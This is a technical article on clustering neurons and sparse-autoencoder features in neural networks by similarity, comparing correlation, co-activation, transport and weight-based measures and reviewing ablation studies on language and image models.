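# Clustering neurons and features by similarity: similarity measures, agglomerative and spectral methods, and their failures

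## What is grouped, why, and in what steps

Clustering by similarity sorts the internal parts of a neural network into groups, in the hope that each group matches something the network does. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal mechanisms relate to its behaviour. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Engineers choose the layers and their connections, but training sets millions or billions of numbers without labelling which of them work together. Clustering is an attempt to recover those groups from measurements.

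### The units

A *unit* is whatever component the researcher groups. The oldest choice is the neuron. Each layer of a network turns one list of numbers into another, and a neuron is one position in such a list. Its value, called its activation, is a weighted sum of its inputs passed through a simple nonlinear function. In language models, interpretability researchers mostly study the neurons in multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are blocks that process each token (a word or piece of a word) separately. MLPs alternate with attention blocks, which carry information between tokens.

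Neurons are easy to locate but often hard to interpret. A *polysemantic* neuron responds to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Elhage and colleagues noted in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that polysemantic and cleanly interpretable neurons occur in the same layer, and that neurons in the first MLP layer of a language model are often extremely polysemantic.

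Their explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents more concepts than the layer has dimensions by giving each concept a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. So many directions cannot all be at right angles, so the concepts interfere. The network can tolerate this interference if few concepts occur at once.

Two neurons can represent three concepts if their activations can be negative and the concepts have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which lie 120 degrees apart. The reading for each concept is the dot product of the activations with its direction, with negative results set to zero. If only the first concept is present, the activations are (1, 0) and the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the other two concepts occur together, the activations add up to (−1, 0) and the readings are 0, 0.5 and 0.5, which are the right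 concepts at half strength. Rare concepts seldom occur together. But the first neuron takes a nonzero value for all three concepts, so anyone who inspects it alone will find it polysemantic. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes such a network as a compressed version of a larger, hypothetical one in which every neuron stands for a single concept.

Superposition and polysemanticity are distinct. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats superposition as one possible cause of polysemantic neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) cites a different proposal, by Nick Cammarata, that a neuron that seems to mix unrelated things has often generalised step by step across related ones.

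If superposition is right, the useful units are directions, which researchers have to find. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small auxiliary network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations as a sum of directions, using only a few at a time. A *transcoder* has a similar form but predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it approximates the MLP's computation. The directions that either network learns are called *features*, and each feature has a strength that is zero on most inputs.

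*Parameter subcomponents* are pieces of the weights themselves. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, approximate each weight matrix W by a sum of rank-one matrices:

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

Each rank-one matrix, or subcomponent, measures how far the incoming activations point along V_c and writes that amount along U_c. Training favours decompositions in which only a few subcomponents matter on any one input. Decomposing a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters gave 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 remained in use, with about 205 used at a typical token position.

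Neurons are again serious candidates for clustering. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the newer SAE features.

### Reasons for grouping

The most obvious reason to group neurons and features is that there are so many of them. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open language model, has 14,336 MLP neurons in each of its 32 layers, almost 459,000 in all. Bushnaq and colleagues mention an SAE with 16 million features for a single layer of GPT-4. Researchers who trace the computation behind one answer work with far fewer, because they keep only the features that contributed to it. Even so, they have usually had to merge these features by hand into *supernodes*, groups that play a similar role. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out to automate this step in *ADAG*.

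Units and learned features also duplicate each other, so a researcher who has read one copy learns little from the next. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, trained 270 small networks to classify handwritten digits under various kinds of regularisation, including dropout, which switches off random units during training. They expected dropout to blur any groups by spreading each function over many units, but it made the groups much sharper. The number of groups hardly changed, but the units within each group became near-copies of each other, perhaps so that one can supply the information when another is off. Learned dictionaries also contain duplicates, since a larger dictionary often splits one feature into several.

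Some functions require several units acting together. For example, English requires a word that starts with a vowel sound after the article *an*, and Shilov and colleagues found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, one in each of six layers, that promote such words. They tested these neurons by *ablation*, which here means setting activations to zero, and measured the change in the model's next-token prediction by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they differ. On 8,000 prompts ending in *an*, ablating the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. When they instead kept those six, plus four neurons that matter on a large share of all prompts, and ablated the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, the median was only 0.053.

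Ablating one neuron at a time would have missed this group. In a further test on 100 prompts, with the other neurons in the six layers already ablated, removing any one member left the mean divergence between 0.06 and 0.07. Removing all six members raised it to 4.56. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. A group that copies names from earlier in the text is less redundant, and removing just one of its neurons raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

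### The assumption behind the method

Researchers cannot directly observe which units work together, so they measure similarity and assume that units that are similar by some measure belong to the same working part of the network. Lange and colleagues use this assumption to give a working definition of a module as a set of units with high similarity to each other and low similarity to the rest. They offer the definition as a basis for experiments and do not claim that it settles what a module is. One reason for their caution is that dropout raised their modularity score by making units redundant, which, as they remark, has little to do with the common-sense meaning of a module.

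The assumption can also fail in the other direction, because neurons in the same part can be dissimilar. In a part that works in stages, for example, one neuron might detect a plural noun and a later neuron might use that signal to promote *are*. The two may respond to different words and have different effects, so a similarity measure could place them far apart. The choice of measure also matters, because grouping units by the inputs they respond to often gives different groups than grouping them by their effects on the output.

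A more basic premise is that the network has separate parts to find. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network does not use all of its mechanisms equally on every input. They point out that nobody could otherwise decompose it into separable functional units.

### The four steps

The procedure is to choose the units, compute a similarity matrix, divide it into groups, and test the groups.

Researchers can cluster the units of each layer separately or cluster units from many layers together. They must also decide whether to group units or inputs. Suppose a researcher runs 1,000 texts through a layer of 64 neurons and records the activations in a table, with a row for each text and a column for each neuron. Clustering the rows gives groups of texts that produce similar activity, and these groups describe the data as the network represents them. Clustering the columns, which is the subject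 here, gives groups of neurons that behave alike across the texts, and these groups describe the network. The same algorithms work for both.

A *similarity matrix* holds one number for each pair of units, higher for more similar pairs. It is symmetric, and many methods also require that it have no negative entries. With n units there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs: 2,016 for 64 neurons, about 50 million for the 9,972 subcomponents in use in the 67-million-parameter model, and about 105 billion for all the MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B. At that size researchers do not compute the whole matrix. Shilov and colleagues took the five most influential neurons per layer on each prompt and kept only pairs that appeared together at least five times and far more often than chance would predict.

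The division into groups is easiest to see on a small matrix. Take four neurons with these similarities:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| **2** | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| **3** | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| **4** | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Neuron 1 resembles neuron 3, and neuron 2 resembles neuron 4. The high numbers are scattered only because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. In the order 1, 3, 2, 4 the same matrix becomes:

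| | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| **3** | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| **2** | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| **4** | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The high values now fill two square blocks along the diagonal. Similarity averages 0.85 within the two pairs and 0.15 between them. Such a matrix is called *block-diagonal*, and a clustering algorithm in effect searches for the row and column order that produces these blocks.

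Such a picture can mislead, because the search will find some blocks in almost anything. Four neurons, for example, can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each of the six similarities falls within a pair in exactly one of those splits. The best split must therefore have a within-pair average at least as high as the average over all six, even if the similarities are pure noise. With 64 neurons there are far more possible groupings, and the best of them will look better still. Lange and colleagues therefore ran the same analysis on 500 untrained networks to see how much block structure appears without any learning.

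Blocks are therefore hypotheses, usually tested by intervening on a group and observing the output. In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They had divided the neurons behind this and similar answers into 64 supernodes. The model normally gives *Austin* a probability of 96.5%. Ablating a supernode tied to Dallas and Texas cut this to 52.7% and raised *Oklahoma* to 22.1%. Most of the other supernodes had little effect on the top answers when ablated alone. This may be due to redundancy of the kind seen with *an*, or many of the groups may contribute little to answering this question.

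The choices at each step differ a good deal between studies:

| | Units | Similarity | Division | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lange and colleagues | Neurons of one hidden layer | Eight measures, based on responses to inputs or on effects on the output | Search for the grouping with the highest modularity score, which compares similarity inside groups with chance | Comparison with untrained networks and between measures |
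| Arora and colleagues, *ADAG* | MLP neurons that contribute to an answer | Likeness in which input tokens drive a neuron and which output tokens it promotes | Spectral clustering, which uses eigenvectors of a matrix built from the similarities | Ablating or amplifying a group |
| Shilov and colleagues | MLP neurons of 30 layers | Joint influence on the same prompts, beyond chance | The Leiden algorithm, which finds densely connected groups in a graph | Ablating a group, then ablating everything else in its layers |

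### Partitions, hierarchies and overlapping groups

A *partition* puts every unit in exactly one group. Lange and colleagues write it as a table with a row for each unit and a column for each group, where 1 marks membership. For the four neurons above, the rows are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The same notation allows *soft* assignment, where a row such as (0.7, 0.3) divides a unit between two groups and still sums to 1.

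A *hierarchy* is a series of partitions, each nested in the next. In the example, neurons 1 and 3 join first, at similarity 0.9, then neurons 2 and 4 at 0.8, and finally the two pairs. The researcher can stop at whichever level is useful. Bushnaq and colleagues merged subcomponents this way until one group remained, then went back to the level where further merging no longer shortened their description of which components the model uses. They seldom needed the resulting groups, because most subcomponents were interpretable on their own.

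*Overlapping groups* let a unit be a full member of several groups at once. Soft assignment does not allow this, since a larger share in one group means a smaller share in another. Overlap is hard to avoid with polysemantic neurons, because a neuron that fires for both city names and date formats belongs in two groups and a partition can place it in only one. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) reports both overlap and hierarchy. Its method builds each feature from a few neurons that are active on the same inputs, and some combinations of neurons recur across features with related meanings.

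Shilov and colleagues list the partition as a limitation of their method, because it can separate neurons that work together or assign a shared neuron to only one of the groups that use it. As a partial remedy, they repeated the division at six levels of granularity and pooled the groups, so that a neuron could appear in more than one. At the best single level, the groups accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 5.7% of new prompts. The pooled groups did so on 10.3%, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Some of the gain from pooling may come from capturing mechanisms of different sizes rather than from allowing overlap.

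## Similarity from activations: correlation and co-activation

The simplest way to build a similarity matrix is to record activations and treat two units as similar if their activations rise and fall together from token to token. Lange and colleagues call such measures *upstream* because they depend on how units respond to the input, not on how they affect the output. These measures need little compute because they require no gradients or interventions.

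### Covariance and correlation

Let a_i(t) be the activation of unit i at token t, and let ā_i be its average over T tokens. The *covariance* of two units is

cov(i, j) = (1/T) Σ_t (a_i(t) − ā_i)(a_j(t) − ā_j)

It is positive if the units tend to exceed their averages on the same tokens, and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the *correlation*, which lies between −1 and 1:

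r(i, j) = cov(i, j) / (σ_i σ_j)

Suppose that on four tokens neuron A has activations 1, 2, 3, 4, neuron B has 10, 20, 30, 40, and neuron C has 4, 3, 2, 1. A and B have a covariance of 12.5 and a correlation of 1, while A and C have a covariance of −1.25 and a correlation of −1.

Covariance keeps the scale of the activations, so neurons with large activations dominate the covariance matrix. If neuron B's activations are always ten times neuron A's, B's covariance with any other neuron is also ten times A's. Correlation discards scale, which is usually an advantage because scale can be arbitrary. For example, if a neuron passes positive values through unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, multiplying its incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's output unchanged. The disadvantage is that a neuron whose activation barely varies counts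 as much as one that varies widely, so a neuron with almost no influence can join a group because of tiny fluctuations.

To keep negative entries out of the matrix, researchers can use the *absolute correlation* |r|, which treats units that oppose each other the same as units that agree. A and C then have the highest possible similarity. This is reasonable for finding neurons that carry the same information, since A's activation determines C's, but less reasonable for finding neurons with the same function, because a neuron for singular nouns could be grouped with one for plural nouns. Setting negative correlations to zero avoids this, but it makes opposed neurons look unrelated.

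All of these measures also miss nonlinear relationships. A neuron with activations 4, 1, 1, 4 on the same tokens has zero correlation with A, even though A's activation determines its activation.

### Five measures for sparse features

A feature learned by a sparse autoencoder is zero on most tokens, and researchers often record only whether it fired. For a pair of features, N tokens then reduce to four counts:

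| | j fires | j does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **i fires** | m₁₁ | m₁₀ | n_i |
| **i does not fire** | m₀₁ | m₀₀ | N − n_i |
| **Total** | n_j | N − n_j | N |

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, compared five ways of turning these counts into a similarity:

- simple matching = (m₁₁ + m₀₀) / N
- Jaccard = m₁₁ / (n_i + n_j − m₁₁)
- Dice = 2m₁₁ / (n_i + n_j)
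- overlap = m₁₁ / min(n_i, n_j)
- phi = (m₁₁m₀₀ − m₁₀m₀₁) / √(n_i (N − n_i) n_j (N − n_j))

Simple matching is the share of tokens on which both features fire or neither does. Jaccard is the share of tokens on which both fire, out of those on which at least one fires. Dice equals 2J/(1 + J), where J is the Jaccard score, so it ranks pairs in the same order. Overlap is the share of the rarer feature's firings on which the other feature also fires. Phi is the Pearson correlation between the two features, with firing coded as 1 and not firing as 0.

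Three pairs of features over 10,000 tokens show how much these measures can differ. In pair (a), each feature fires 100 times, and 50 of those firings coincide. In pair (b), each fires 100 times and they coincide once, the number expected by chance (100 × 100 / 10,000 = 1). In pair (c), one feature fires 50 times and the other fires 1,000 times, including on all 50 tokens where the first fires.

| Pair | Matching | Jaccard | Dice | Overlap | Phi |
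|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) related | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| (b) unrelated | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| (c) nested | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.21 |

Simple matching is nearly useless here. Two rare features are both inactive on almost every input, and this shared inactivity gives the unrelated pair a score of 0.98, higher than the nested pair's score.

Pair (c) might be a feature for the word *Monday* and a feature for days of the week in general. Jaccard cannot exceed the ratio of the two frequencies, 50/1,000, so the pair scores 0.05 even though the features overlap as much as their frequencies allow. The phi of 0.21 is also the maximum for these frequencies. A researcher who keeps only pairs with a phi above 0.3 would keep (a) and lose every pair like (c), even when the nesting is perfect.

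Overlap finds nested pairs, but it also gives high scores to features that are active nearly everywhere. If one feature fires on 9,000 of 10,000 tokens and an unrelated feature fires on 100, they will fire together on about 90 tokens by chance, for an overlap of 0.9. Jaccard can also be high by chance when both features are common. Two unrelated features that each fire on half of all tokens have a Jaccard similarity of 0.33, the same as pair (a). Phi is zero in both cases because it subtracts the co-activation expected by chance, given how often each feature fires. Shilov and colleagues made a similar correction for frequently influential neurons, using a z-score for each pair's joint count.

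Phi is also poor at detecting when two rare features exclude each other, as they might if they stand for alternative readings of the same word. If two features each fire 100 times but never together, their phi is −0.01, barely different from the zero of an unrelated pair.

### Lobes in a feature dictionary

Li and colleagues used these measures to test whether features that fire together also point in similar directions. They studied Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, using a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features, of which an average of 41 are active on each token. Its input is the layer 12 residual stream, the running total to which every block of the model adds its output. They ran the model on 50,000 documents from The Pile, a large public collection of text and code, using at most 1,024 tokens from each.

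They counted a feature as firing if its strength exceeded 1, and two features as co-occurring if both fired anywhere within the same block of 256 tokens. They chose a long block to find features that belong to the same document, not just to the same token. They then computed each of the five similarities for every pair, applied spectral clustering, and called the resulting groups *lobes*, by analogy with the brain.

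With two lobes, roughly half the features were active on code and mathematics and the other half on English prose. With three lobes, the English group mostly split into a lobe for short messages and dialogue and a lobe for long scientific papers. All five measures recovered the code and mathematics lobe.

Li and colleagues formed the lobes without using the features' directions, so they could then test how well the lobes matched those directions. First, they clustered the same features again by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions (the directions the autoencoder adds together to rebuild the activations). They compared the two groupings using adjusted mutual information, which measures how much a feature's group in one clustering reveals about its group in the other, corrected for chance. Second, they trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to predict a feature's lobe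 from its direction and tested it on the 20% of features held out from training. Phi gave the closest match between lobes and directions on both tests.

The control for the first test used shuffled labels for the direction-based clusters, and the control for the second used random directions in place of the feature directions. The real results lay 954 and 74 standard deviations from the control results, respectively, so chance does not plausibly explain the match.

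These figures show that a relationship exists but do not measure its strength. With 16,000 features, shuffled labels give almost the same agreement each time, so even a modest relationship lies many standard deviations from the shuffled average. Some relationship is also expected because of how a sparse autoencoder works. A feature fires when the activations point far enough along its encoder direction, which is usually close to its decoder direction, so features with similar decoder directions will often fire on similar text.

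The controls also test only the link between co-occurrence and direction. Li and colleagues call the lobes functional, but they mean that features in the same lobe tend to fire together within a document. They did not ablate a lobe to see what the model could no longer do.

### Modules within single prompts

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) did test their groups by intervention, in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. They also studied Gemma 2 2B, but they used a much shorter window and linked features across layers.

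Their method starts from one prompt, such as a few example sentences about capital cities followed by "The capital city of China is". In each layer, they keep every feature that ranks among the five most active at any token. They then link two features in adjacent layers if the correlation between their activations across the prompt's tokens exceeds 0.9. Next, they remove features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in a large corpus, since these tend to be too generic to interpret. The modules are the connected components of what remains, which are sets of features joined by chains of links.

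In a short prompt, a correlation of 0.9 between two features often means only that they fire on the same word. If two features are each active at only one token, and it is the same token, their correlation is exactly 1, however strongly each one activates. With so few tokens, some high correlations will also arise by chance. The method therefore produces only candidates, and the interventions are needed to determine which of them matter.

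For most prompts, only two or three modules had a large effect on the output when ablated. When prompted for the capital of China, Gemma 2 2B normally gives *Beijing* a probability of 97%. With the China module ablated, the top answers were Madrid (39%), Warsaw (10%) and Rome (9.5%), all capitals of other countries. With the capital-city module ablated instead, *Beijing* fell to 6.4% and *China* rose to 6.7%. Deng and colleagues obtained identical China modules from prompts about the capital and about the currency.

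They then tried to change answers in a predictable way. They ablated the module for something in the prompt and amplified another module, by raising each of its features by a fraction of the highest strength seen when the activations were collected. Asked for the main language of China, with the China module ablated and the Nigeria module amplified, the model gave *English* a probability of 71%, followed by *Yoruba*. These tests used differently worded prompts from the ones that had produced the modules. The concepts were ten countries, eleven English words and eight verbs, and the relations were things to ask about them, such as a country's currency, a word's French translation or a verb's past tense. The success rates were:

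| What the intervention changed | Country facts | Word translation | Verb transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept (China to Nigeria) | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation (capital to language) | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

The results for country facts also held in the larger Gemma 2 9B, at 93%, 97% and 92%. On verbs, steering towards a synonym, an antonym or the past tense never succeeded when only the relation was changed. When Deng and colleagues amplified the module for the verb *sink* and asked for a past tense, the model sometimes answered *sought* or *slid*. They suggest that the module may stand for words beginning with *s*. Features that fire together on *sink* could well include some for its spelling, and co-activation on that word cannot separate them from features for its meaning.

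Ablating the modules mostly preserved other abilities. Ablating country-fact modules left accuracy at 100% on verbs and on other country facts, and reduced it to 93% on translation. The verb modules were less specific, and ablating them reduced accuracy to between 63% and 73% on all three tasks.

This is much stronger evidence than agreement with feature directions, but the results don't depend on co-activation alone. Deng and colleagues chose the modules for each concept and relation by hand, partly based on how ablation changed the output, and they combined several modules into one for translation and verbs. They also chose the amplification strengths that gave the highest success rates. Success at changing the country fell from 96% to 54% when the strength doubled from 0.1 to 0.2.

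The baseline used only the single most influential feature for each concept or relation. On country facts it reached 83%, 83% and 75%, against 96%, 93% and 90% for the modules. Several features therefore worked better than one, but this baseline does not show whether *co-active* features work better than an equally large set chosen another way.

The 1% cut-off makes the modules easier to read, but it excludes common features that the model uses for almost everything. When Deng and colleagues ablated those features, the model's output became incoherent.

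### Comparing contexts instead of counting coincidences

Under a joint-firing measure, two features that respond to the same idea in different sentences score zero unless they fire within the same window. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) instead represents each feature by the model's internal activations at up to 500 tokens where the feature is strongest, and weights each token by the feature's strength there. It compares two features using the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total work needed to move one weighted set of points onto the other, where moving weight farther takes more work.

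Cao and colleagues evaluated the measure for clustering on 200 prompts. For each prompt, they extracted the 50 features that mattered most for the model's prediction and merged them into five supernodes by agglomerative clustering, which repeatedly joins the closest groups. A language model then saw half of a sample of each supernode's features and wrote a caption for the supernode. It had to pick out the other half from a mixture with an equal number of features from outside the supernode, so guessing would score about 0.5. They repeated the test with 200 features and 20 supernodes.

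| Distance | Gemma 2 2B, 50 features | GPT-2 small, 50 features | Gemma 2 2B, 200 features | GPT-2 small, 200 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein | 0.605 | 0.688 | 0.640 | 0.737 |
| Wasserstein replaced by distance between averages | 0.564 | 0.670 | 0.624 | 0.710 |
| Cosine of decoder directions | 0.519 | 0.690 | 0.552 | 0.718 |
| Straight-line distance between scaled decoder directions | 0.549 | 0.557 | 0.620 | 0.720 |

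The new measure came first in three of the four settings and tied with decoder cosine in the fourth. The second row suggests that the spread of a feature's contexts contains some information that is lost when they are averaged. But the scores are not far above chance, especially on Gemma, and the lead over the best alternative with 200 features is only about 0.02. Groups also score higher on this test when a language model can describe them. The members of a group can share a clear theme without working together, and this experiment did not ablate the supernodes to check whether they do.

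Cao and colleagues then applied Jaccard similarity to the clusters themselves. They collected prompts with similar behaviour and grouped the features behind each answer into ten supernodes. For each pair of features, they divided the number of times the two shared a supernode by the number of times either appeared. Clustering the features by these scores gave groups that recur across prompts. For prompts that continue a numbered sequence, one group detected opening brackets and another identified the pattern from earlier numbers. A group that recurs is less likely to be a coincidence of one prompt, but the prompts are alike, so features can still recur together because of what the prompts have in common.

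### Shared subject matter

Under any measure based on activations, two features can look similar because they belong to one mechanism, or because the texts that activate one also tend to activate the other. A feature for Python's indentation and a feature for the names of sorting algorithms will both be active in programming tutorials, even if neither affects the other and they influence different predictions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) notes that large co-occurrence often arises when one concept is highly correlated with another in the data.

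Phi does not remove this effect, because it corrects for how often each feature fires overall but not for where it fires. Suppose half of a corpus is code and half is prose, and two features each fire on 2% of code tokens, independently of each other, and never in prose. Across single tokens, their phi is only 0.01. But each feature is almost certain to fire at least once in a 256-token block of code. If the researcher counts joint firing by block, phi rises to 0.99, even though it is still zero within the code blocks alone.

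The lobes in *The Geometry of Concepts* come from a similar setting, with 256-token blocks and a corpus that mixes code, papers and conversation. To find out what each lobe specialised in, Li and colleagues ran another 10,000 documents and recorded which lobe had the largest share of its features firing in each block. The leading lobe varied with the type of document. This supports their labels for the lobes, but it also means that differences between types of text could account for much of the division into lobes. Repeating the clustering within a single type of document would help test this, since any remaining groups could not be due to differences between code and prose.

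Sometimes researchers want to group features by subject matter. Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, linked features by their Jaccard similarity across a biology textbook, and features from the same chapter ended up near each other. They take this as a sign that the graph captures how the subject is organised. Part of the result may come from how they selected features, since they considered whether each feature was concentrated in particular chapters. To describe mechanism, they built a separate graph in which a transcoder links features in one layer to features in the next.

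Before building either graph, they removed features for punctuation, formatting and general textbook language by comparing the biology text with textbooks on history and geology. Otherwise these features would have been linked to many others, because a feature that is active nearly everywhere overlaps with most other features.

### The choice of window

The example of code and prose also shows that measured similarity depends heavily on the window, the stretch of text within which two firings count as joint. A short window can miss a real connection. Suppose one feature fires on opening brackets and another on the matching closing brackets. They are never active on the same token, so their token-level phi is slightly negative, even though they almost always fire in the same sentences.

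A long window makes unrelated features look similar, at least under measures that do not correct for chance. The unrelated features of pair (b) each fire on 1% of tokens. If they fire at random, each appears in about 92% of 256-token blocks, and their Jaccard similarity rises from 0.01 to 0.86. Real features tend to fire in bursts, which makes the effect smaller, but it still favours common features over rare ones.

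Winnicki and colleagues compared four windows on the same textbook: sentences, paragraphs, subchapters and chapters. They counted a feature as present in a sentence if its highest activation there passed a threshold set for that feature, and as present in a larger window if it was present in any sentence of it. The graphs for sentences and paragraphs matched the book's structure best. Chapters are probably too coarse, because a textbook has few of them and many features will appear in exactly the same ones.

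The amount of co-activation also depends on the feature dictionary. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom (2024) found that most features are independent and that only a small fraction form clusters that co-occur more often than chance predicts. In *SAE Latent Co-occurrence*, Clarke reports that the clusters in GPT-2 small become smaller and rarer as the autoencoder gets larger, and suggests that they are a product of small dictionaries with coarse features. If so, some clusters found with a small dictionary would be absent from a larger one trained on the same model.

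Features that activate independently can still have overlapping effects. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) tested sparse autoencoders while controlling how strongly concepts were correlated in the training data. Each feature corresponded to at most one concept, but steering the model with a single feature generally changed many concepts, even when the concepts had been evenly distributed in training.

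## Similarity from weights and feature directions

Measures based on activations depend on the text that the researcher runs through the network. After training, the researcher can instead measure similarity without any text, using the strength of the connections between neurons or the angle between the directions of learned features.

### Connection strength

A network's weights already form a graph, with neurons as nodes and connections as edges. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) weights each edge by the absolute value of the connection's weight, so a connection that strongly suppresses a neuron counts as much as one that strongly excites it. The graph includes the input pixels and the outputs but not the biases. For convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, the nodes are channels (one per filter), and each edge's weight is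 the sum of the absolute weights linking two channels.

Clustering by connection strength usually produces groups that span several layers and contain neurons that exchange signals, whereas clustering by correlation groups neurons that behave alike. Edges run only between adjacent layers, so two neurons in the same layer have a similarity of zero even if they are exact copies. Copies can still join the same group because they connect strongly to the same neighbours.

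Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering to divide each network into 12 groups. They scored the division by its normalised cut (n-cut), which is the sum over all groups of the share of a group's connection weight that leads outside it. With 12 groups the n-cut can be at most 12, and a lower value means a more clusterable network.

Clustering finds some groups in almost anything, so Filan and colleagues compared each network with 50 copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. The copies contain the same weights, so if a trained network has a lower n-cut than its copies, the difference must come from how its weights are arranged. They call the n-cut itself a measure of *absolute* clusterability and the comparison with shuffled copies a measure of *relative* clusterability.

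Most of their experiments used networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained to classify images of digits or clothing. Before training, these networks had n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4, so about 86% of an average group's connection weight led outside it. Training lowered the n-cut in nearly every condition, and pruning 90% of the weights lowered it further. Dropout improved both absolute and relative clusterability, consistent with Lange and colleagues' finding that dropout sharpens groups based on activations. Penalties on large weights lowered the n-cut before pruning but made networks less clusterable relative to their shuffled copies.

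An earlier version of this work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), used 4 groups and 320 shuffles. It trained ten pruned networks in each condition, with these results:

| Images | Dropout | Networks below all 320 shuffles | Mean n-cut | Mean n-cut of shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | No | 7 of 10 | 2.00 | 2.04 |
| Digits (MNIST) | Yes | 10 of 10 | 1.84 | 2.04 |
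| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | No | 10 of 10 | 1.88 | 1.99 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Yes | 10 of 10 | 1.73 | 2.01 |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | No | 1 of 10 | 2.06 | 2.00 |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | Yes | 9 of 10 | 1.84 | 2.00 |

The differences are often statistically clear but small. In the digit networks without dropout, on average 50% of a group's connection weight went outside the group, compared with 51% in the shuffled copies. Five of the ten CIFAR-10 networks without dropout were *less* clusterable than all of their shuffled copies.

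The 2020 experiments also linked clusterability to learning. After pruning, networks that failed to learn random labels for random images were about as clusterable as their shuffles. But with 3,000 random images, few enough to memorise, all ten networks trained without dropout had lower n-cuts than every shuffle. Random labels contain no natural subtasks, so a network can become clusterable without dividing its task into meaningful parts.

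For larger networks, the 2021 results depend on the type of network and how it was trained. Most of the mid-sized convolutional networks that Filan and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 were not clearly more clusterable than their shuffled versions. The exceptions were trained with both pruning and dropout. Six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, were each more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled versions.

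Filan and colleagues also designed a task to encourage separate processing. They placed two narrow images side by side and trained networks to output the sum of their class numbers, modulo 10. A network could process each half separately and combine the results at the end. As a control, they trained networks on pairs of images from the same class, with that class as the answer. Compared with the control networks, the networks trained on sums were more clusterable relative to their shuffles, but their n-cuts were no lower.

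### Training for separable groups

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, found that ordinary training leaves groups highly entangled. They scored a single weight matrix W by the share of its squared weights that connect neurons in the same group:

C = Σ_(i, j in the same group) W_ij² / Σ_(all i, j) W_ij²

Suppose two input neurons connect to two output neurons, with weights of 3 inside each group and 1 between groups. Then C = (9 + 9) / (9 + 9 + 1 + 1) = 0.9. If the groups are equal in size and unrelated to the weights, C is about 1/k for k groups.

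They used spectral clustering to look for groups with a high score. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the best division into two groups scored only about 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance. Pythia-70m, a small language model, also scored 0.60 with two groups. With four groups it scored 0.24, slightly below the chance level of 0.25.

They then assigned neurons arbitrarily to equal groups before training, rather than clustering them afterward. Adding C to the training objective rewarded the network for concentrating its weights within those groups. Two epochs of fine-tuning raised Pythia's score for four groups from 0.24 to 0.97. A small transformer trained on modular addition became completely separable and still solved the task, apparently with the same algorithm as an ordinary model.

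Golechha and colleagues tested what each group did by switching off either that group or all the others. In the separable CIFAR-10 network, one group could recognise trucks without the other three, and switching it off made accuracy on trucks collapse. However, arbitrary groups in an ordinary network also specialised in particular classes, so the separation had not created the specialisation.

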